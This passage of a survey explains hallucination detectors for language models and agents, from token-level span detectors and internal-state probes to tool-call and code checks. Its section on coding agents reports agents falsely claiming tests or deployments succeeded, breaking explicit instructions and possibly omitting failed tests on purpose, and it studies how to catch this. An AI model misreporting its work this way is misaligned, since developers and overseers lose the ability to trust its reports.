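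O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Direction of Truth*, tested two checks of this type as baselines. If *X* is the source and *Y* the answer, they compute

word novelty = 1 − |*n*-grams(*Y*) ∩ *n*-grams(*X*)| / |*n*-grams(*Y*)|

entity novelty = |*E*(*Y*) \ *E*(*X*)| / |*E*(*Y*)|

An *n*-gram is a sequence of *n* words, here one to three, and *E* is the set of named entities. Word novelty is the share of the answer's *n*-grams that are missing from the source, and entity novelty is the share of its named entities that are missing.

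These checks did fairly well on news summaries with planted false details, where the word measures came within about 15 points of a method that scored an F1 of 0.97 to 0.99. They did poorly on ContraTales, a set of 2,000 stories whose last sentence may contradict the beginning, as when a bald character goes for a haircut. There, the word measures scored an F1 of 0.66 and the entity measures 0.55. If half of the endings are contradictions, a program that flagged every ending would score 0.67.

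### LettuceDetect: a detector that labels every token

A detector can learn to compare meanings. *LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) trains one on RAGTruth, a dataset of 18,000 answers by six language models. The models answered questions from retrieved passages, wrote reviews from business data and summarized news articles. People then marked the unsupported spans.

One passage in RAGTruth explains that the third quartile separates the lowest 75% of the data from the highest 25%. A model's answer refers to the "highest 75%". Checking only whether the answer's numbers appear in the passage would miss this error, because 75% appears there, but the annotators marked it as a conflict.

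LettuceDetect checks each token of the answer instead of splitting the answer into claims. It uses ModernBERT, an encoder, which is a network that reads text in both directions and doesn't generate any. The encoder receives the context, question and answer together and estimates the probability that each answer token is unsupported. LettuceDetect then groups neighbouring tokens with a probability above 0.5 into a span.

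When a detector marks spans of text, researchers compute precision and recall over characters. A detector that finds an error can still score poorly if it marks too much text around it. If only "$9.60" is wrong and the detector flags "Shipping cost $9.60", it flags 19 characters, including all 5 wrong ones. Its recall is 100%, its precision is 26%, and its F1 is 0.42.

| Method on RAGTruth | F1 for whole answers | F1 for spans |
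|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo with a prompt | 63.4% | 28.3% |
| Llama-2-13B, fine-tuned | 78.7% | 52.7% |
| LettuceDetect, large version | 79.2% | 58.9% |
| RAG-HAT, a fine-tuned 8B model | 83.9% | Not measured |

GPT-4 Turbo found 97.9% of the answers with errors, but more than half of its flags were false alarms. LettuceDetect was more balanced, with a precision of 80.4% and a recall of 78.1%. It has only 396 million parameters and can check 30 to 60 answers per second on one graphics processor, so a developer could feasibly run it on every answer.

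It did much worse on news summaries, where it found only 35% of the unsupported text. It also read at most 4,096 tokens at a time, which is too few for many agent trajectories, and its training data contained no code or command output.

### Extending it to code and tool output

Kovács and Recski later joined a larger group to fill this gap. In July 2026, Kovács and colleagues published 74,285 new examples based on code, tool output, research papers, README files and Wikipedia. People would need a long time to mark errors in so much technical text, so the researchers planted the errors themselves:

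1. They started from a correct answer. For code, this was the real fix for a problem reported on GitHub, taken from a benchmark called SWE-bench. For tool output, a model wrote a short answer from the relevant lines of a test log, a file search or a similar result.
2. A language model proposed a small replacement that would make the answer wrong.
3. A program made the replacement, which gave the exact position of the false characters.
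4. Automatic checks rejected replacements that were too large, changed nothing or gave themselves away with words such as "incorrect". About half of the attempts on code passed.

In the call `torch.cuda.set_active_device(gpu)`, for example, only the invented name `set_active_device` counts as the error.

Choosing the evidence was harder for code than for documents. A correct fix often calls functions defined in other files, and a checker can't tell real functions from invented ones without seeing those files. The researchers therefore added the missing definitions to the context, taking them from the code as it was before the fix, and looked up how to call functions from outside libraries.

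Their best detector is a small language model, Qwen3.5-2B, which they fine-tuned to read up to 32,768 tokens and list the unsupported strings with their categories. They also trained an encoder similar to the original LettuceDetect. The table lists span F1 from best to worst.

| Source of the answers | Fine-tuned 2B model | Encoder | gpt-oss-120b with a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| README files | 0.866 | 0.751 | 0.666 |
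| Wikipedia | 0.817 | 0.708 | 0.658 |
| Research papers | 0.749 | 0.579 | 0.602 |
| PsiloQA (questions in 14 languages) | 0.732 | 0.714 | Not tested |
| Tool output | 0.719 | 0.588 | 0.331 |
| Code | 0.602 | 0.508 | 0.177 |
| RAGTruth | 0.574 | 0.528 | Not tested |
| All together | 0.689 | 0.642 | Not tested |

The original LettuceDetect scored only 0.172 on code. Large judge models failed there too, mainly because they flagged correct new code as unsupported. A fix has to contain lines that aren't in the repository yet, so the right test is whether those lines follow from the request and fit the existing code. A prompt that explained the task raised the precision of Nemotron-3-Ultra, a model with 550 billion parameters, only from 0.11 to 0.13. MiniCheck-7B, which had the highest combined score in the RAGognizer comparison, caught every wrong code answer, but with a precision of 0.50. Since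 half of the answers were wrong, it must have flagged nearly all the correct ones too.

These scores are hard to apply to real use because the errors were planted. The fine-tuned model did worst on RAGTruth, where language models made the errors and people marked them. Vague span boundaries may explain part of this, but planted errors may also be easier to find. The new model's span score on RAGTruth was slightly lower than the original LettuceDetect's, although its F1 for whole answers was higher, at 81.8%.

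Label quality also varies. Kovács and colleagues reviewed all 2,038 code examples in the test set with help from Claude Sonnet 4.6, and dropped 23 of them. The tool-output labels went through only the automatic checks.

The three categories of error differ in how hard they are to detect. The researchers rejected any invented name that appeared in the evidence, so searching the evidence for each name in the code examples would reveal every fabricated method. This search would also flag new names in correct code. Wrong fields and conditions, which use real names and look normal, were the hardest errors to detect. The detector was also less reliable at classifying errors than at finding them. Its F1 fell from 0.689 to 0.585 when it also had to identify the correct category.

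### ReDeEP: weighing recall against reading

The detectors above look only at text. *ReDeEP* (2024) instead examined the model that writes the answer. Its theory is that errors arise when the model relies more on what it recalls from its weights than on the retrieved documents, as in the refund agent's 90-day claim.

Tan and colleagues took their external context score and parametric knowledge score from *ReDeEP*. They computed the context score separately for each attention head, one of the parts of a layer that decide which earlier tokens to read. If *r* is a sentence of the answer, *A* the head's attention and *c*\* the passage that receives the most of it, the score is

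*c*\* = argmax *A*(*r*, *c*)

ECS = cos(*e*(*r*), *e*(*c*\*))

Here *e* turns a text into a vector that represents its meaning, and the cosine is close to 1 if two vectors point in nearly the same direction.

The parametric knowledge score belongs to a feed-forward layer. If *x* is the hidden state before the layer, *x*′ is the state after it, and *p* converts a state into probabilities for the next token, the score is

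PKS = (1 / |*r*|) Σ JS(*p*(*x*), *p*(*x*′))

The sum runs over the tokens of the sentence, and JS is again the Jensen–Shannon divergence. *ReDeEP* then combines the two types of score with a regression.

Tan and colleagues' small model, Qwen3-0.6b, has 28 layers with 16 heads each, which gives 448 context scores (one per head) and 28 parametric scores (one per layer). They removed redundant scores and trained a classifier on the remaining 341. *ReDeEP* found that in Llama models, a head's context score was closely related to how strongly it copies text, and so could concentrate on copying heads. Tan and colleagues didn't find this relationship in their model and had to use all the heads.

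The theory doesn't explain misreadings such as the $9.60 shipping charge. The context score may also miss wrong numbers. "You have 90 days to return it" and "Returns are possible within 30 days" are very similar in meaning apart from the number, so the score may be high even though the claim is wrong. A text search would catch that error.

The labels are another weakness in Tan and colleagues' results. LettuceDetect marked the hallucinated spans, and the researchers kept an answer only if at least one of two judge models agreed with its verdict. This left 1,852 of 3,000 answers, presumably the clearer cases. A classifier trained on these labels may have learned some of LettuceDetect's mistakes.

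### Letting a second model read the answer

Because commercial models seldom expose their hidden states, Tan and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 mini write answers and fed them to Qwen3-0.6b, whose internal scores they gave to the classifier they had already trained. Here are the results next to those of two judges:

| Detector for GPT-4.1 mini's answers | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on Qwen3-0.6b's internal scores | 62.9% | 94.0% | 75.4% |
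| Qwen3-0.6b as a judge | 78.8% | 31.3% | 44.8% |
| GPT-5 as a judge | 91.7% | 66.3% | 76.9% |

The classifier nearly matched GPT-5's F1, though it raised more false alarms and missed fewer errors. It also did much better than the small model acting as a judge, so the internal scores contained information that the model's verdicts didn't reflect.

When Qwen3-0.6b scores an answer that GPT-4.1 mini wrote, the scores measure only how well the answer fits the source by Qwen3-0.6b's estimate. That is enough to detect an unsupported claim. But because Qwen3-0.6b did not write the answer, its scores cannot show whether GPT-4.1 mini recalled a claim or read it in the source.

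#### The observer-model probe

O'Neill and colleagues used a simpler version of this approach in July 2025. They gave a separate "observer" model the source followed by the text to check, then applied a linear probe to the observer's hidden state at the last full stop. The probe has the same form as the probes for source and for invented entities, and needs only one pass through the text.

The data consisted of 1,000 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, 1,000 from the BBC, and the ContraTales stories. For each news article, a version of GPT-4.1 wrote either a faithful continuation or one with a plausible but false detail. The probe had an F1 of 0.99 on the CNN and Daily Mail articles and 0.97 on the BBC ones. With Gemma-2-9B as the observer, it needed only a single middle layer to reach 0.98 on the CNN and Daily Mail articles.

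On ContraTales, the probe's F1 fell to 0.75. It reached 0.84 with the largest observer, Gemma-2-27B, so a stronger observer seems to help with contradictions that require some reasoning. Lookback Lens, which compares attention to the source with attention to the new text, was only 5 to 8 points behind the probe on news but scored 0.48 on ContraTales.

The news results are probably too optimistic. The same model wrote the faithful and the false continuations under different instructions, so the two groups may differ in style as well as accuracy. Simple word counts also performed well, which suggests that many of the planted details stood out. Still, the probe's signal has some connection to how models hallucinate, because O'Neill and colleagues could raise or lower a model's hallucination rate by changing its hidden states along the direction the probe had found.

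#### Proxy analysers

In *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026) had seven open models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, read existing answers together with their sources. They combined 18 types of features from each reading, including attention to the source, the spread of that attention, and the strength of each feed-forward layer's output. Some of these features closely follow *ReDeEP*'s two scores. In one of their classifiers, a random forest, attention to the source and its spread accounted for more than 88% of the total feature importance.

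For each answer token *i*, they also computed a grounding score:

τ*ᵢ* = (1 / (*N*ₗ*N*ₕ)) Σ α*ᵢ*(*t*)

The sum covers the attention α from the token to every source token *t*, over all *N*ₗ layers and *N*ₕ heads per layer. The lowest τ in an answer belongs to the token that attended least to the source, which an average over the whole answer would hide. A downward slope means attention to the source fades as the answer goes on.

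Singh and colleagues trained their classifiers on 72,135 examples from five datasets, and also trained a specialist on RAGTruth alone. On RAGTruth, each reader's best AUC was between 0.814 and 0.837, compared with 0.733 for token-level *ReDeEP*. They report a gain of 7.4 to 10.3 points, although their weakest configuration gained only 6.5. The size of the reader hardly mattered. The smallest model reached 0.825, and the 3B Llama model did slightly better than the 8B one.

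The advantage over *ReDeEP* is less clear than it appears from these figures. The best F1 was 0.717, almost the same as *ReDeEP*'s 0.713. One of the 18 features is the score of another hallucination detector, HHEM-2.1, so not all of the gain comes from the reader's internal signals.

Singh and colleagues also cut every source to 1,200 characters, or roughly 300 tokens, when training the analysers. Kovács and Recski measured an average of 801 tokens for RAGTruth examples, so the analysers probably received only part of the source in many cases. A detector that does well without all the evidence may be relying partly on other differences between good and bad answers.

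The results on new data are consistent with this. On LLM-AggreFact, which Singh and colleagues kept out of training, the analysers' balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on supported and unsupported claims) was 67.1% to 69.9%. MiniCheck-FT5, a detector that uses only text, reached 75.0%. Between six and nine signals per model reversed direction, so values that had indicated an error now indicated a correct answer. Singh and colleagues blame the longer sources, which average about 3,000 characters. They expect that retraining with longer texts would close most of the gap, but they haven't tested this.

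### When the source is real but doesn't support the claim

An agent that searches the web usually cites its sources. Checking a citation means confirming that the source exists, which catches fabricated references, and that it supports the claim. The second check is harder because someone has to read the source.

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measures both types of failure. The benchmark has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A language model playing the user asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three answers. The model under test must cite a source for every factual claim. One model wrote that SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge". It cited a real paper, but according to that paper, the answers should not change over time.

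For everything except programming, the checking works as follows:

1. A language model extracts single claims with their citations, and the researchers sample up to five from each answer.
2. The judge searches the web for the source, in up to five rounds, and stops early if it has enough evidence.
3. It downloads the full text, including PDF files, and selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.
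4. It decides separately whether the reference is right and whether the content supports the claim. A claim that fails either test counts as a hallucination.

Reading the full text is the main improvement over an earlier method called SAFE, which uses only the short excerpts that a search engine returns, so a true claim can look unsupported if the evidence is in a table or a footnote. To compare the methods, two postgraduate students spent about ten hours checking more than 120 claims from ten answers. The new judge matched their decisions on 97.0% of references and on 87.9% of content checks, which ask whether a paper supports a claim. SAFE matched 94.0% and 81.8%. The students themselves agreed on 92.5% of the content checks.

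The results below are for the research questions. The last column, calculated from Fan and colleagues' figures, gives the share of claims with a correct reference that the source still didn't support.

| Model | Reference wrong | Content unsupported | Unsupported despite a correct reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | About 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% | About 24% |
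| GPT-5.2 thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | About 66% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% | About 49% |

Web search nearly eliminated wrong references for both models, but it reduced errors in content much less. Even when GPT-5.2 used search and gave a correct reference, the source didn't support about half of its claims. A check that only confirms that a link works or that a paper exists would pass all of these unsupported claims.

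The difference between the two models may partly reflect which sources they chose. Claude cited more encyclopaedia articles, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers. These papers are often available only as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from a search result, so the model may have read an abstract or an excerpt and filled in the details from its weights.

With search, Claude's overall hallucination rate fell from 60.0% to 30.2%, but its rate on programming questions rose from 25.7% to 29.0%. GPT-5.2's rate on legal questions also rose slightly, from 33.5% to 35.6%. The questions are deliberately difficult, and half of the research questions concern papers with few citations, so rates in everyday use are probably lower. Newer models may also do better.

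Depending on the model, 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in the first answer reappeared later in the conversation.

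## Detecting wrong tool calls, faulty code and false reports of actions

Suppose the customer with the kettle now asks for her money back. The refund agent has three tools:

- `get_order(order_id)` returns an order record.
- `get_policy()` returns the policy document.
- `issue_refund(order_id, amount)` sends money to the customer.

*Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) sorts wrong tool calls into five types. The table applies them to the refund agent.

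| Type of error | Example | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Function that doesn't exist | `cancel_order("A-1047")` | The list of tools |
| Wrong function | `issue_refund` when the customer only asked about the deadline | The customer's request |
| Wrong or invented argument | `get_order("A-1074")` for order A-1047 | The customer's request |
| Missing argument | `issue_refund("A-1047")` without an amount | The tool's definition |
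| Tool bypass | An order record that the agent wrote itself, without calling `get_order` | The log of calls |

The ground truth for the first four is in the context, even when the error comes from the weights. The agent may write `cancel_order` because many shop systems in its training data had that function, but the list of tools is enough to show that this shop's system doesn't. Remembered interfaces cause more trouble when an agent writes code, because the definitions of the public libraries it uses may not be in its context.

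Before a tool call runs, an ordinary program can compare it with the tool definitions and catch a missing argument or a nonexistent function. This comparison can't show that a refund is premature or that A-1074 is somebody else's order. Healy and colleagues' formal definition of an argument error has a similar gap, because it covers only values that the function can't accept. It would not count the invented identifier BOND-1 as an error, since the tools in that example accepted any string.

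### A probe for tool calls

In January 2026, Healy and colleagues tested whether a model's hidden states reveal a wrong call before the tool runs. They obtained labelled examples as follows:

1. They took conversations from Glaive, a public dataset in which each request comes with a reference call.
2. They removed the reference call and kept the request and its context.
3. The model wrote its own call, and they saved the hidden states of its last layer.
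4. They compared the two calls. If the function names or the normalized arguments differed, they labelled the model's call as hallucinated.

Healy and colleagues describe this training as unsupervised because nobody has to label the model's calls by hand, but it still needs a reference call for every request. It also penalizes calls that do the same job in a different way. For example, a calculator call with "48 / 2" would presumably count as wrong if the reference had "48 × 0.5". They acknowledge that equivalent calls are hard to recognize.

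The detector reads the hidden state *h* at three places in the call, joins the results and passes them through a small neural network:

*z* = [*h*(name), mean *h*(arguments), *h*(end)]

*p* = σ(*w*₂ · ReLU(*W*₁*z* + *b*₁) + *b*₂)

Here *h*(name) belongs to the first token of the function name and *h*(end) to the closing bracket. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and *p* is the estimated probability that the call is wrong. If *p* exceeds a threshold, the harness can block the call or ask the user to confirm it. The formula requires a tool call, so it's unclear how the detector would score a tool bypass, where the agent makes no call.

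The choice of tokens seems to matter little. Healy and colleagues compared ten ways of condensing the hidden states of Qwen-7B, and all ten gave an AUC between 0.716 and 0.721. The input sizes they list for the main experiment match a single hidden state instead of three joined together, so the main results may come from a simpler or compressed version.

The study covers calculators and tools for personal finance, health, sustainability and shopping, with 2,411 calls per model according to the text. The fourth column below gives the accuracy of a detector that never flags a call, calculated from the number of correct calls.

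| Model | Share of calls that were wrong | Accuracy of the probe | Accuracy without any flags | Recall on wrong calls | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 24% | 86% | 76% | 53% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43% | 73% | 57% | 61% | 71% |
| Qwen-7B | 17% | 74% | 83% | 62% | 34% |

The probe reached its best accuracy, 86%, on GPT-OSS-20B, but its recall there was only 53%, so it missed almost half of that model's wrong calls. For Qwen-7B, flagging no calls would have been more accurate than using the probe.

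Even these figures may overstate the classifier's performance. Healy and colleagues reserved 20% of the data for testing, but the counts behind their results add up to the full 2,411 calls for two of the models and 2,000 for Qwen-7B. The results may therefore include calls that the classifier saw in training. Healy and colleagues also don't break the results down by type of error, so readers can't tell how many of the detected errors a simple comparison with the tool definitions would have caught.

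Healy and colleagues compared the probe with two methods that each have the model write the call three times and check whether the versions agree. Both methods were about 94% to 95% accurate for all three models, well above the probe, and almost every call they flagged was wrong.

The probe caught 53% of wrong calls for GPT-OSS-20B and 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, while the sampling methods caught 79% and 73%. The probe did better only on Qwen-7B, with 62% against about 45%. Healy and colleagues nevertheless credit the probe with higher recall, but the recall figures they use for it are averages over correct and wrong calls, which overstate how many wrong calls it catches. Its remaining advantage is that it needs little extra computation, because it uses hidden states that the model computes anyway.

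### Attention as a graph

*Does the Optimal Hallucination Detector for Agentic Tool Calls Depend on Model Scale?* (Noël, Srinivasan and colleagues, July 2026) compared this type of probe with detectors that read only the model's attention. Healy and two of her colleagues also worked on this study.

Attention determines how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. Noël and colleagues treat the tokens as points in a network and the attention between two tokens as the strength of the link between them. For each layer, they average the attention over all heads and ignore its direction. If *W* is the table of link strengths, and *D* has each token's total link strength on its diagonal, they compute the matrix

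*L* = *D* − *W*

The smallest eigenvalue of *L* is always 0. The second smallest, known as the Fiedler value, measures how well the network holds together. Imagine three tokens in a row, where the first link has a strength of 1 and the second a strength of *w*. The Fiedler value is

λ₂ = 1 + *w* − √(1 − *w* + *w*²)

If both links are strong (*w* = 1), the value is 1. It drops to about 0.15 if the second link weakens to 0.1, and to 0 if that link disappears, because the third token is then cut off from the others. Noël and colleagues associate low values with hallucinated calls. This is plausible for an invented order number, which has no source in the customer's request and so may be only weakly linked to it.

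They tested three main detectors:

- The hidden-state probe reads the same three places in the call as the probe in Healy and colleagues, but in eight layers instead of one.
- The layer-by-layer attention probe takes the Fiedler value and four related measures from every layer and usually passes them to a set of decision trees.
- The summary attention probe describes how each measure changes through the layers, using statistics such as its average and slope.

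The calls again came from Glaive, with 750 to 1,000 per model. Noël and colleagues kept calls with the same reference answer together when they split the data, so a detector couldn't succeed by memorizing those answers. The table gives the AUC on test calls.

| Model | Hidden-state probe | Layer-by-layer attention | Summary attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.922 | 0.918 | 0.856 |
| Gemma 4 2B | 0.967 | 0.918 | 0.894 |
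| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.947 | 0.957 | 0.896 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.948 | 0.933 | 0.905 |
| Phi-4 Mini (3.8B) | 0.969 | 0.924 | 0.432 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.848 | 0.870 | 0.888 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.882 | 0.917 | 0.907 |

With one exception, the detectors worked well. Noël and colleagues also recommend a different detector for each model size, such as summary attention for 8B models and layer-by-layer attention for 14B models. The evidence for this is weak, because each test set had only about 110 to 150 calls and the confidence intervals of the three detectors overlap for every model except Phi-4 Mini.

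Scores differed in a second experiment, which used about 437 calls per model. The hidden-state probe reached 0.916 on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.848 in the table, a gap larger than most of the gaps between detectors. The attention probes improved steadily from the 1B to the 8B Llama model, whereas in the main experiment layer-by-layer attention did worst on the 8B model. The results differ partly because the second experiment used only eight layers per model.

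The exception is summary attention on Phi-4 Mini, which scored 0.432, below chance. Noël and colleagues attribute this to grouped-query attention, a design in which several attention heads share part of their computation to save memory. That can't be the whole explanation, because they report that all three Llama models use the same design, and summary attention worked on them. Until the cause is known, developers would have to test the detector on each new model.

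The best weighted average of the attention and hidden-state scores beat the better single detector by only 0.004 at most, which suggests that the two detectors mostly find the same errors. Attention probes have the small practical advantage of not needing hidden states, but commercial interfaces seldom expose either attention or hidden states. An approximation cut the time to compute the graph measures from 3.3 seconds to 19 milliseconds per call.

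#### Several calls in one task

Noël and colleagues also used 500 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark for tool use. These tasks required two to four calls at once, while the detectors had trained on single calls.

| Model | Hidden-state probe | Layer-by-layer attention |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.898 | 0.894 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.800 | 0.742 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.679 | 0.842 |

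The scores are lower than on Glaive but mostly still useful. They are also imprecise, with an interval from 0.750 to 1.0 for the hidden-state probe on Llama-3.2-3B.

The calls in BFCL's tasks run in parallel. Noël and colleagues have not tested their detectors on an agent's loop, where one call's result becomes context for the next. If the refund agent looks up A-1074 by mistake, it receives a stranger's order record. A call that then refunds the amount in that record matches its context, so a detector that looks for weak links to the context may find nothing wrong with the refund and would have to catch the mistaken lookup instead.

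### Does it help to sample a call several times?

Repeated sampling beat the probe in Healy and colleagues' study. Noël and colleagues had each model write the call five times, but agreement between the versions was almost useless for four of the models, with an AUC of 0.508 for Llama-3.2-1B, 0.505 for Llama-3.2-3B, 0.512 for Qwen-2.5-3B and 0.500 for Phi-4. Gemma 4 2B had an AUC of 0.180, which means its wrong calls tended to show more agreement than its correct ones. Noël and colleagues reversed the score for this model and report its AUC as 0.820.

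The two studies contradict each other even though both drew on Glaive, and their different measures of success can't explain why. In the first study, sampling caught 73% of errors for Llama-3.1-8B without false alarms, which is equivalent to an AUC of about 0.87 for a detector that gives only yes-or-no answers.

The choice of models may explain some of the difference between the results. Only Llama-3.1-8B appears in both studies, and Noël and colleagues report no sampling result for it. Models that are confident in their wrong calls will repeat them, as some models repeat wrong answers to factual questions, so agreement between samples won't reveal the error.

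The amount of randomness could matter even more. With randomness set to zero, a model writes the same call every time, whether right or wrong, and the AUC is exactly 0.5. Phi-4's score of 0.500 would fit this. Neither study states the setting for the repeated calls, although Noël and colleagues turned randomness off when they recorded hidden states. The setting can't have been zero for Gemma 4 2B, because agreement clearly varied.

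The results in the first study are also suspiciously good. The check raised no false alarms and caught most of the wrong calls, so the models must have repeated every correct call identically and varied most of the wrong ones. This could happen with simple calculations, but the results would look the same if the sampled calls had been compared with the reference call instead of with each other. That second explanation is a guess, since Healy and colleagues describe only a consistency check.

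They also seem to have tested sampling and the probe on different calls. The accuracy and recall they report for sampling imply that about 24% of the Llama calls and 11% of the Qwen calls were wrong, while the shares in the probe results were 43% and 17%.

The two studies therefore don't settle whether sampling works, but a developer can easily test it on a particular agent. The model can generate a call several times without the harness running any of the versions, and an ordinary program can compare their function names and arguments, whereas comparing free text usually takes another language model.

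### Faulty code

A coding agent uses tool calls to edit files and run commands, but most of what it writes is code. Researchers disagree about what counts as a hallucination in code. *CodeTD* (2026) counts any code that doesn't solve the problem in the prompt. This definition is easy to measure with tests, but it treats a small logic error the same as an invented function and doesn't show where the error came from.

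*LLM Hallucinations in Practical Code Generation* (2025) uses categories that say more about the source. It examined Python code by six models and sorted the errors by what they conflict with: the requirements of the task, the context of the project, or factual knowledge. Suppose a coding agent has to write the shop's refund function:

- The code conflicts with the requirements if it refunds the shipping charge although the developer asked it not to.
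- It conflicts with the project if it calls `order.total_paid()` and the project defines no such method.
- It conflicts with factual knowledge if it gives a public payment library an option that the library doesn't have.

A context checker can find the first two if it sees the request and the relevant files. The option probably came from the weights, and the library's documentation or installed version can show that it doesn't exist.

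*A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a project in which researchers hand-annotated 3,892 misused library methods and 2,560 misused parameters.

Code, unlike prose, can be run to check for errors. A call to a method that doesn't exist usually stops the program with an error, and in some languages the compiler reports it before the program runs. Mistakes are harder to detect when the program runs but returns the wrong result, especially if no test covers that result.

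*CodeTD* tries to predict such failures from attention, much like the graph measures of Noël and colleagues. It classifies solutions by the pattern of attention connections between the problem description and the generated code, assuming that faulty code has a different pattern. *CodeTD* reports that the classifier transfers between benchmarks and between code models. But it only labels a solution as a whole, so the developer still has to find the fault.

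*CoHalLo* (2025) aims to locate hallucinations within code. Every program has a syntax tree, which records how its parts fit together. For `total = price + shipping`, the tree has an assignment at the top, with the name `total` on one side and the sum of two names on the other. *CoHalLo* trains a probe to reconstruct the tree from the model's hidden states, then compares the result with the code's actual tree. Where the two differ, it marks the code as a likely hallucination, because the hidden states apparently didn't represent its structure correctly.

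This idea's weakness is that wrong code can have the right structure. `days <= 90` and `days <= 30` have syntax trees of the same shape, but only one matches the shop's policy. *CoHalLo* leaves meaning, the flow of data through a program, and tests on other programming languages to future work. Wrong values and conditions were also the hardest errors for the span detector that Kovács and colleagues trained, so neither approach seems to solve this problem.

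### False reports of finished work

An agent can call the right tools, read the results and still report them falsely. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how often this happens, using 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. Of these, 5,785 came from *SWE-chat*, a public dataset of sessions by open-source developers.

GPT-5.4 searched each session for episodes where the developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. A second pass discarded almost half because the conversation didn't support them, leaving 16,118. Two experts reviewed a sample of 200 and judged 93% genuine. GPT-5.4 then labelled what had gone wrong, and an episode could have several labels.

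| What went wrong | All episodes | In code editors | On the command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Misread the developer's intent | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
| Reported its own work falsely | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |
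| Ran a malformed command or tool call | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% |

False reports were about eight times as common as malformed calls. Typically, the agent claimed that tests, uploads or deployments had succeeded, and the next message showed that they hadn't. In about 28% of the false reports, the agent also broke an explicit instruction, for example by claiming to have met a condition when the required file was missing.

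The comparison with malformed calls exaggerates the difference somewhat. A malformed command usually returns an error message, which a false report does not, so the agent can fix the command before the developer has reason to complain. The figures also leave out every false report that the developer believed, and those may do the most harm.

False reports made up a growing share of the episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, but they did not necessarily become more frequent, because the number of episodes per user message fell. The growth was not statistically significant within editor sessions or command-line sessions alone. Part of it may be explained by command-line sessions, which had more false reports and became more common towards the end of the period.

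#### Checking a report against the record

The trajectory often contains enough evidence to check a report. A checker can take each statement about finished work, look for the tool call that would support it, and read the result. Here is how this would work for a coding agent that reports "All 12 tests pass":

| What the trajectory contains | Verdict on the report |
|---|---|
| The agent ran all 12 tests after its last edit, and they passed | Supported |
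| Two of the tests failed | Contradicted |
| All 12 tests passed, but the agent changed the code afterwards | Unsupported, because the result is out of date |
| The agent ran 5 of the 12 tests, and they passed | Overstated |
| The agent started the tests but never read the result | Unsupported |
| The agent ran no tests | Unsupported |

An ordinary program can do much of this by recording the order of edits and test runs and how many tests passed. It can't easily check a report such as "the login page works now", because whether that is true may depend on what the page looks like in a browser. It also misses omissions unless someone specifies what a complete report must include.

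The context checkers described earlier might pass the third case, because the trajectory contains a result with 12 passing tests. To catch it, they would need to account for the result being from an earlier version of the code.

#### Mistakes and deliberate misstatements

A false report can be an honest mistake or a deliberate misstatement, and the trajectory may or may not contain evidence of which it was. Suppose again that the agent reports 12 passing tests:

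- If the log says "10 passed, 2 skipped", the agent probably misread it. This is an ordinary faithfulness error, like the wrong shipping charge.
- If the agent wrote in its reasoning that two tests had failed and that it would leave this out, the report contradicts information it had just stated. This is the strongest evidence of a deliberate misstatement that a trajectory can offer.
- If the agent ran no tests and its reasoning doesn't mention them, the report has no basis, but its cause is unclear. The model may have generated a typical closing message for a coding task, much as it generated BOND-1, without any sign that it represented the claim as false.

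Even the second case isn't conclusive, because a model's written reasoning may not fully describe how it produced its answer. Many products also hide the reasoning, leaving only the log and the final message. If the report then contradicts a clear test failure in the log, the model may have either misread the log or deliberately misstated the result.

In real sessions, the cause of a false report is often unclear. Tang and colleagues labelled 48% of the causes of false reports "cannot determine". Some of the evidence may have been lost because they shortened the agent's long messages before GPT-5.4 read them. The other causes are uncertain too. GPT-5.4 matched the experts' final labels for causes in 72% of a sample, and the experts had agreed in only 65%.

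An experiment can reveal more than a single trajectory can. Sethi and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash gave false reports about failed tools almost only when the tool's reply carried no error status. The model seems to have reported the failure when the context clearly identified it as one. A general tendency to deceive users would poorly explain this pattern.

The cause of a false report matters more to whoever builds the agent than to the developer who receives it, who at first only needs to run the tests again. Clearer status messages from the tools could reduce misreadings, and a harness could expose invented results by attaching the actual test results to every report. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may also contribute, because it is easier to reward working code and completed tasks than honest reports, but they can't test this explanation with their logs.

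## Locating the step where a trajectory went wrong

Once an agent writes something false, the claim becomes context for its later steps, which can then be faithful to their context and still wrong. Suppose the customer asks on 20 November whether she can still return the kettle. The refund agent searches the shop's help pages and misreads the return period:

| Step | What the agent writes | Follows from its context? | True? |
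|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "The kettle arrived on 3 October." | Yes, from the order record | Yes |
| 2 | "The help page allows returns for 60 days." | No, the page allows 30 | No |
| 3 | "The deadline is 2 December." | Yes, from steps 1 and 2 | No |
| 4 | "Today is 20 November, so she is in time." | Yes, from step 3 | No |
| 5 | "You can return the kettle until 2 December." | Yes, from steps 3 and 4 | No |

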